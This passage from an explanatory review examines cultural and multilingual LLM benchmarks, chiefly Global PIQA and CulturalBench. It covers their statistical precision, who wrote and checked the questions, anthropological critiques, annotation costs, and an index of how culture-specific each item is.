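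Four small Nigerian languages (Ekpeye, Idoma, Isoko and Urhobo) explain some of the gap, but cannot explain all of it. They are four of the 16 Sub-Saharan languages in the parallel set, and no model scored above 66% in any of them. Even if Gemma had only guessed in those four, scoring 25%, it would have averaged about 72% in the other 12, still well below its European score.

For each language, the paper gives the highest score any model reached on each set. The scores cannot be compared directly, because random guessing gets 25% on the parallel set, which has four options per question, and 50% on the non-parallel set, which has two. The last two columns correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random, as Romney and colleagues assumed of their informants.

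| Language | Best score, parallel | Best score, non-parallel | Estimated share known, parallel | Estimated share known, non-parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | 89% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% | 93% | 52% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% | 55% | 78% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% | 47% | 92% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% | 16% | 50% |

Model accuracy drops most from the parallel to the non-parallel set in Lingala and Plateau Malagasy. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models handle the languages better than the cultural knowledge. These drops are too large to be due to chance, and the correction makes them look even larger.

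The last three rows are a reason for caution, though. If the gap between the sets measured cultural knowledge, the models would know Isoko culture far better than they know the Isoko language, which is hard to believe. More likely, the group that wrote the Isoko, Urhobo and Idoma questions made them easier than the parallel ones. The Lingala questions may be harder. Many of them concern rural life in Central Africa, including how to prepare cassava, cook termites and build a house, and a Lingala speaker who grew up in Kinshasa might also get some of them wrong. No Lingala speaker's score is available. Asking ten speakers to answer both sets would show how much of the 20-point drop is due to the models rather than to harder questions.

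Scores for other models are patchy. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Global PIQA* page, which collects published results, listed 11 models, two from Google and nine from the Chinese company Alibaba. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 93.4%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 92.8% and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus with 89.8%. Gemini 3 Pro was already several months old, as Google DeepMind had published its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) in November 2025.

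Smaller models still score poorly in some languages. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) tested several in 59 languages. Magistral Small, a 2025 model from Mistral, scored 78.9% in English, 68.1% in German, 36.0% in Arabic and 29.4% in Bengali. Scores as low as the last two probably come from the four-option set, where guessing would score about 25%. On the two-option set, guessing would score about 50%, so scores this low would suggest a fault in the testing. Global PIQA scores are hard to interpret without knowing which set they come from.

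### How much 100 questions can tell

A score on 100 questions is an estimate, and another 100 questions from the same writers would give a somewhat different one. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* questions, the standard error, or typical size of the difference, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 90% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points. The 95% margin is about two standard errors, which gives a range of roughly 84% to 96%. The margin is wider when comparing two languages, because both scores have errors. A model that gets 90% in Swahili and 95% in Polish is not necessarily better at Polish, because the margin on that difference is about seven points.

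Averages are much more precise than scores for individual languages. A score near 90% over all 13,600 non-parallel items has a margin of error of about half a point. Global PIQA therefore works well for ranking models overall and finding large gaps between regions, but poorly for ranking individual languages.

Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan, is the clearest example of how little one language's question set can show. The best model scored 59%, only 1.8 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing between two options, with a standard error of 5 points. A single guessing model would score at least that high about 4% of the time.

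The 59% is even weaker evidence because it is the highest of many scores. Among the seven closed models alone, independent guessing would produce at least one score of 59% or higher about 27% of the time, so the result is consistent with no model understanding any Burushaski. The same is true of Ekpeye on the parallel set, where the paper reports scores of 18% to 33% for six closed models, none clearly different from the 25% expected from guessing. The 68-point gap that Chang and colleagues report for Gemini 3.1 Pro is between a perfect score in English and a score close to guessing in Ekpeye.

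Users of the benchmark sometimes make the problem worse by testing few questions per language. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) reports scores for each language that are all multiples of 3.33 points, which suggests 30 questions per language. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024), answering directly, scored 83.3% in Hungarian and 73.3% in English. With 30 questions, that gap is three questions, and the English score alone has a margin of error of about 16 points.

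The formula also treats the questions as a random sample, which they are not. One person wrote the whole Burushaski set. A different writer would have brought different habits and interests, as with the five people who wrote most of CommonsenseQA, and the six-point margin does not account for that. A second set by another writer would show how large the effect is, and the data to check it already exist for languages where several groups contributed.

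### One profession in 65 countries

Global PIQA is much broader geographically than the older benchmarks. It has 36 language varieties from South Asia and 18 from Sub-Saharan Africa, whereas Social IQa and PIQA have only English. It still has no language indigenous to the mainland Americas, which are represented only by English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Eight of the 18 Sub-Saharan varieties are spoken mainly in Nigeria. Global PIQA has no set in Akan, Ewe or Ga, three of Ghana's main languages, although three contributors work at Ashesi University in Ghana.

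Major machine learning venues made clear that they would not review papers with co-authors at institutions on the US government's SDN sanctions list, so Chang and colleagues rebuilt the dataset without those contributors' questions. They do not say how many people this affected or which languages those people spoke.

Demographic narrowness is harder to see, and Global PIQA may have increased it. Most of its writers do the same kind of work, whereas Mechanical Turk's workers came from more than one profession. Global PIQA's writers are at least university students, read English well enough to follow the guidelines and correct translations, and could take the time to write 100 questions in return for co-authorship. A fisherman, a market trader or a grandmother who speaks only Zarma could know more about local common sense than any of them, but had no practical way to take part and little reason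 to want co-authorship.

Some groups also collected questions from people outside the group. A Javanese speaker hired five other writers through Prolific at £8 an hour, and the group writing Algerian and Moroccan Arabic recruited volunteers in open online communities. Other groups may have written about lives unlike their own. The Central Kurdish set concentrates on village life and traditional crafts, and the two makers of the Albanian set mostly live outside the Albanian-speaking area, which they say may have affected their choice of topics. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are snapshots from the people who wrote them and do not necessarily represent whole cultures.

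The paper names almost all of its writers and their institutions, which is more than any of the 30 benchmarks in Kraft and colleagues' audit did for its crowd workers. But it deliberately does not match writers to languages, because some do not want strangers asking them for help with other projects. Readers therefore cannot tell how old the Sundanese writers are or whether the person who wrote the Lingala questions has ever cooked termites. A summary for each set, giving the number of writers, their ages and schooling, and where they grew up and live now, would provide much of this information. For languages with only one or two writers, where even a summary could identify someone, the organisers could ask permission first.

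## Objections from anthropology to culture benchmarks

Global PIQA and earlier projects changed who writes the questions and who answers them. Other critics object to the questions themselves, whoever writes them. They argue that culture is something people do together, that it changes with the occasion, and that a fixed list of questions and answers records only its surface.

*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) bases its criticism of culture benchmarks on the history of anthropology. In 1911 Franz Boas rejected describing peoples by lists of traits. In 1973 Clifford Geertz called for "thick description", which explains what an act means to the people involved. A benchmark might test whether a model knows if restaurant customers tip. A thick description of tipping would also cover who may refuse a tip, what a regular customer means by leaving nothing, and how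 the waiter interprets it.

### Four ideas of culture, six problems

AlKhamissi and colleagues picked 20 benchmarks by hand, mainly widely cited ones, and sorted them by the idea of culture behind each.

| Idea of culture | What such a benchmark tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether a model can recall customs, foods and festivals | BLEnD |
| Preference | Whether its judgements match a group's values | NormAd, on acceptable etiquette in 75 countries |
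| Performance, also called dynamics | Whether it responds suitably to a particular situation | CuLEmo, on how people in different cultures would feel |
| Bias | Whether it falls back on stereotypes | BBQ, on social groups in the United States |

Most of the prominent benchmarks treat culture as facts to recall or attitudes to match. The paper also checks each benchmark for six problems.

| Problem | Example | Benchmarks marked |
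|---|---|---|
| Material or workers come from online platforms | Social Chemistry takes its situations from Reddit | 20 |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label | 16 |
| Survey scales replace moral judgement | MoralBench relies on a theory that psychologists built from Western samples | 7 |
| Countries stand for cultures | CultureAtlas records norms in the form "In Chinese culture..." | 6 |
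| Makers assume that people agree | Social Chemistry collects varied reasons but uses the most common answer | 6 |
| Questions lack context | CultureAtlas reduces customs to isolated facts | 4 |

These counts are rough. The list has 21 entries instead of 20, and one, CoCo-LM, is a method for training language models rather than a test. NormAd is organized by country, yet the paper does not mark it as treating countries as cultures. AlKhamissi and colleagues say they did not aim for a representative sample, so the six problems are more useful as questions to ask about any benchmark than as statistics about the field.

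Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025) classified 105 benchmarks of cultural alignment and found that most define a cultural group by region (37.9%) or language (28.9%). According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), they also found that 97.1% focus on the majority, leaving three that address diversity within a group.

AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that social scientists help lead a project from the start, that benchmark makers treat the nation as one layer of identity among several, and that annotators be free to explain themselves and disagree. They also want communities to help write scenarios and check scoring, and they want benchmarks to record which customs people dispute. They do not test these recommendations or estimate their cost.

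### How people wrote CulturalBench against an AI

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,696 English multiple-choice questions about 45 countries and regions. Each writer started from something in their own daily life, such as Singaporeans using a packet of tissues to reserve a seat. An AI helper turned this into a question with four options, which the writer could edit. The writer then tried the question on an AI verifier and could make it harder, using suggestions from the platform such as negating the question. One finished item asks which gesture is *not* a common way for Moroccans to show respect to their grandparents.

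Each writer's limit was between three and seven questions, depending on how many writers the region had. As a result, no small group of writers dominates the set, unlike in CommonsenseQA.

The writers produced over 3,600 questions, and the researchers removed those that were not specific to a region. They then recruited five people per region on Prolific, all of whom had the right nationality and had mainly lived there before age 18. These checkers could tick several options, or say that a question had no right answer or that they did not know. The researchers kept a question if at least four of the five ticked the same option. Of the more than 3,000 questions checked, 1,696 passed, and 142 of those have more than one correct answer.

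Of the 29 models tested, OpenAI's o1 (late 2024) scored highest on the ordinary multiple-choice version, at 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for people. It scored 61.4% on a stricter version, in which a model judges each option true or false and has to get all four right. A model that judged each option correctly 88.5% of the time, independently of the others, would get the same score, so the drop is less severe than it looks.

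The stricter version was justified because a simple program could beat chance on the multiple-choice version while ignoring the question. The program, written by Chiu and colleagues, picked the option whose wording was most closely associated with the country's name. It scored 40%, where guessing would score 25%. Some items can evidently be answered by knowing which object goes with which country, which is close to what the critics mean by trivia.

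### Which objections fit CulturalBench

AlKhamissi and colleagues, who describe an earlier version with 1,227 questions, list two problems with CulturalBench, its platform and its small number of annotators. The platform criticism is only partly right. The checkers all came from Prolific, but the questions came from people's own observations rather than from Reddit or Wikipedia. For North Africa, 69% of the checkers were aged 18 to 29, 53% were students and 67% were men. The answers about respect for Moroccan grandparents therefore come mostly from young adults.

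The objection to small panels applies fully to CulturalBench. It uses the same rule as INDICA, which requires at least four out of five panel members to agree, and a custom that 70% of people follow passes that rule only about half the time.

CulturalBench's most serious weakness is probably that it treats countries as cultures, though the paper does not mark it for this. One item asks how young people greet elders "in Yoruba culture", but the checkers only had to be Nigerian. Their agreement may show what Nigerians in general know about the Yoruba, not what Yoruba people do. *CulturalTeaming* (2024), which describes the writing platform, shows that in an early version the researchers sorted the writers' own labels by nationality. "South India" and "Hindu Indian" became Indian, "Greek American" became American, and "Maori" became New Zealander.

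Chiu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and partly corrected it. When most checkers answered that they did not know, the researchers sent some of the British and American questions to a narrower group, such as people living in Wales for a question about a Welsh custom. Prolific offers no such filters for most other countries, so a question about a custom of one Indian state was not rechecked in this way.

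The objection that benchmarks assume agreement applies in part to CulturalBench. Allowing several right answers helps, but the four-out-of-five rule removed at least 1,300 questions, and the finished set does not show how many of these were faulty and how many concerned customs that people disagree about. The objection to survey scales does not apply, because CulturalBench asks about practices, not how far people agree with moral statements.

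Nearly every question in CulturalBench names its country. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) points out that people talking to a chatbot do not begin their questions with "in Spain". Unlike FORK and the Ghana–US test, CulturalBench has no questions that leave the country unspecified, so it cannot show which country a model assumes.

### Culture as trivia

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) compiles the limitations reported in 57 papers on culture and language technology. Of these papers, 40% reported covering too few cultures, 28% reported using categories that hid variation within groups, and 12% reported that their data could not change as the culture did. Thirty-six percent of the 57 papers used nationality to define a culture.

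Zhou and colleagues' main argument is that a dataset built from what people write about cultures collects stereotypes, which are separate from what people in those cultures do. For example, people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop". Other Americans associate the word with the Midwest, and could go on doing so after Midwesterners stopped using it. The argument applies directly to CANDLE, the collection of web sentences behind GD-COMET. CulturalBench is less exposed, because people wrote about and checked their own countries, but a writer looking for something distinctive may still pick a well-known emblem. One item asks what Singaporeans add to the end of a sentence, and "lah" is among the options.

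Cha and colleagues (2025) object in *Culture is Everywhere* that researchers look for culture only in tests labelled as cultural. They cite a finding that 28% of MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark, requires culturally sensitive knowledge. They also note that Korean emails to a superior often open with a remark about the season, which English-centred tests of email writing rarely reflect. Improving CulturalBench would not address this, and it is the objection that applies most directly to CommonsenseQA, Social IQa and PIQA, whose makers did not present them as tests of culture.

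### In defence of countries and fixed questions

Countries are a convenient unit because researchers can recruit people by nationality almost anywhere, and laws, school systems and public holidays mostly follow national borders. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), a study of what people in nine countries value in their own cultures, uses countries because that is the norm in the field. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept the nation as a useful category as long as it is not the only one.

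One study suggests that a country label is informative but insufficient. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about their values. Replacing one country's answers with another's distorted the results more than using a smaller random sample from the right country. But demographic groups within a country differed almost as much as countries did, by 0.306 against 0.354 on the study's distance measure. Some of the difference between groups is noise, because each group is smaller than its country's full sample. The study is also limited to values in four Asian countries, and everyday facts may vary less within a country than values do.

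Fixed questions let researchers compare two models, or successive versions of one model over several years, which an anthropologist's open-ended observation would not. But the comparison holds only for one format. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) argues against such tests on the grounds that "culture is not a checklist", and reports that a study of Malaysian culture found a very large gap between multiple-choice and open-ended results. SemEval's organisers found a similar gap for BLEnD.

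Some knowledge is also stable enough to test. CulturalBench asks how many seasons Bangladeshis traditionally recognise and what day Pakistani Muslims hold their main weekly prayer, and neither answer is likely to change soon. Its question about the age at which Germans commonly marry will need updating. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* argues, contrary to the anthropologists, that questions without objective answers tend to become stereotypical.

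A test limited to documented facts would have a different bias. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) audited 4,326 factual benchmark questions, all in English, and found that 39.6% of their source links led to English Wikipedia and 1.0% to Wikipedia in other languages.

The anthropologists' case is strongest on values. Yao and colleagues had participants fill in a standard values questionnaire and then rank the values that mattered in concrete situations. The questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a person would rank higher in about 53% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model matched people's own wording to the questionnaire's categories, and its mistakes would pull the figure towards 50%. Even so, a survey of general attitudes seems a poor guide to what people would do in a particular case. This problem is smaller for questions about household objects.

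### What a more representative panel would cost

Yao and colleagues recruited at least 150 people per country, checked each person's ties to the country, and aimed for a spread of age, gender, region and ethnicity. They adapted these categories to each country, looking at regions in China and ethnic groups in Singapore. They did not sample by class and do not claim to match national population figures.

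CulturalBench gives a sense of the cost. This estimate assumes checkers take 30 seconds per question and earn £8 an hour, the rate a Javanese contributor to Global PIQA paid other writers. Two regions, two age bands and two classes make eight groups. The table shows the cost of checking 3,000 questions, before platform fees, and the margin of error when people are evenly split on a custom.

| People checking each question | Margin for the whole country | Margin for each group | Ratings needed | Pay |
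|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, as in CulturalBench | ±44 points | – | 15,000 | £1,000 |
| 40, with 5 in each group | ±15 points | ±44 points | 120,000 | £8,000 |
| 800, with 100 in each group | ±3.5 points | ±10 points | 2,400,000 | £160,000 |

The middle option, panels of 40, is affordable for a university project. The main obstacle is finding the people, because Prolific had fewer than 30 active annotators from Bangladesh when Chiu and colleagues were recruiting. Researchers would have to hire through local universities, survey firms or community groups, which takes longer and costs more per person. The 800-person option makes sense only for a few hundred questions that a cheaper check has shown to be disputed.

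### Recording the annotators and their disagreements

Documentation is the easiest proposal to carry out. Researchers already have standard forms for it: a data statement describes the speakers and annotators behind a language dataset, and a datasheet records how and why a dataset's makers collected the data. CulturalBench publishes its checkers' age, sex, ethnicity and student status. None of the 30 benchmarks in Kraft and colleagues' audit reported as much about age and sex. Readers can therefore see that the North African panel was young. But CulturalBench reports these figures only by world region, so readers can't look up who approved a given item. Item-by-item records would raise the same privacy problem as in Global PIQA's smallest languages.

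Benchmark builders who already have several votes per question can publish the spread of answers without gathering more data. Five votes give a very coarse picture, but they would at least separate unanimous customs from narrow majorities. The 142 questions with several right answers show what a single gold label leaves out. On the stricter version, models averaged 49.6% on questions with one answer and 20.9% on those with more than one, a gap of 28.7 points, compared with 6.1 points for people. Models tend to settle on one answer, such as chopsticks for China, and reject other correct ones, such as a spoon.

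Chiu and colleagues considered scoring the probabilities that models give to each answer, but doubted that this would change their conclusions, because GPT-4o gave more than 90% probability to about 92% of its answers. Such high confidence is arguably a reason to score probabilities, because a single gold label cannot show whether a model is certain where people disagree, as many did in Nguyen and colleagues' survey.

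### Scoring groups separately

A benchmark's results can be broken down by region or country without running the test again, but each score needs many questions to be reliable. On CulturalBench's stricter version, seven leading models averaged 57.9% on questions about North America and 37.8% on those about the Middle East and West Asia. That gap is larger than chance would explain, but the questions differ between regions, and one set may be harder. Scores for single countries are much less certain. Nigeria has 34 questions, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

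Reducing the margin of error to five percentage points would require about 385 questions per country, or roughly 17,000 for 45 countries. CulturalBench kept about 47% of its submitted questions, and at that rate a benchmark this size would need around 37,000 submissions. At seven questions per writer, that would take more than 5,000 writers. Scoring age groups or regions within each country separately would need a gold label for each group, as INDICA has for the regions of India, but no new questions.

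### Measuring how culture-specific an item is

Ohashi and Iyatomi (2026), in *Conceptual Cultural Index*, propose a score for how specific a sentence is to one country. A language model estimates how common the sentence's content is in each of several countries, from 0 to 1. The index for a target country *t* is

CCI = *p*ₜ − (average of *p* over the other countries)

If the model gives a practice a score of 0.9 in Japan and an average score of 0.2 elsewhere, the index is 0.7. Values near 0 mean the practice is about as common in Japan as elsewhere, and negative values mean it is more common elsewhere.

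The test of the index used 200 sentences about Japanese culture, 200 general ones, five language models and 19 countries. It measured the chance that a randomly chosen Japanese sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen general one. For three of the models, the index did better than asking the model directly how specific a sentence was, for example 91% against 77% for llm-jp 3.1, a Japanese model. For the strongest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the direct question did slightly better, at 96.3% against 95.6%. The advantage of the index may therefore shrink as models improve, but the index also shows in which countries the model rates a practice as common.

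The score depends on the choice of comparison countries. With gpt-oss, the median for the Japanese sentences was 0.84 against the 19 countries but 0.70 against only China, South Korea and the United States, because Japan shares some customs with its neighbours.

Ohashi and Iyatomi then scored the items of JCommonsenseQA, a Japanese commonsense benchmark with 1,119 questions in its development set. More than half (583) scored 0.1 or lower, and 333 scored above 0.5. Grouping the items this way shows a difference that a single accuracy figure does not.

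| Model | Accuracy on items scoring 0.1 or lower | Accuracy on items scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Chinese company, 2024) | 94.0% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (US company, 2024) | 89.9% | 81.4% |
| llm-jp 3.1 (Japanese project) | 96.7% | 94.3% |

Applying the index to CommonsenseQA, with the United States as the target, would be quick and inexpensive but risky, because the index depends on a language model's estimates of what is common where. A model that treats American habits as universal would rate an American item as common everywhere and give it a score near 0, so the index would miss the items that matter most for detecting cultural narrowness. The 400 test sentences cannot reveal this fault, because GPT-5 wrote them and the researchers only filtered them, so they contain mostly differences that a language model already recognises.

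The solution is to replace the model's estimates with ratings from people. With five people in each of the 19 countries, the 1,119 Japanese questions would need about 106,000 ratings, which would cost roughly £7,000 at the rates above. Rating even a few hundred items this way would show how far the model's estimates can be trusted.
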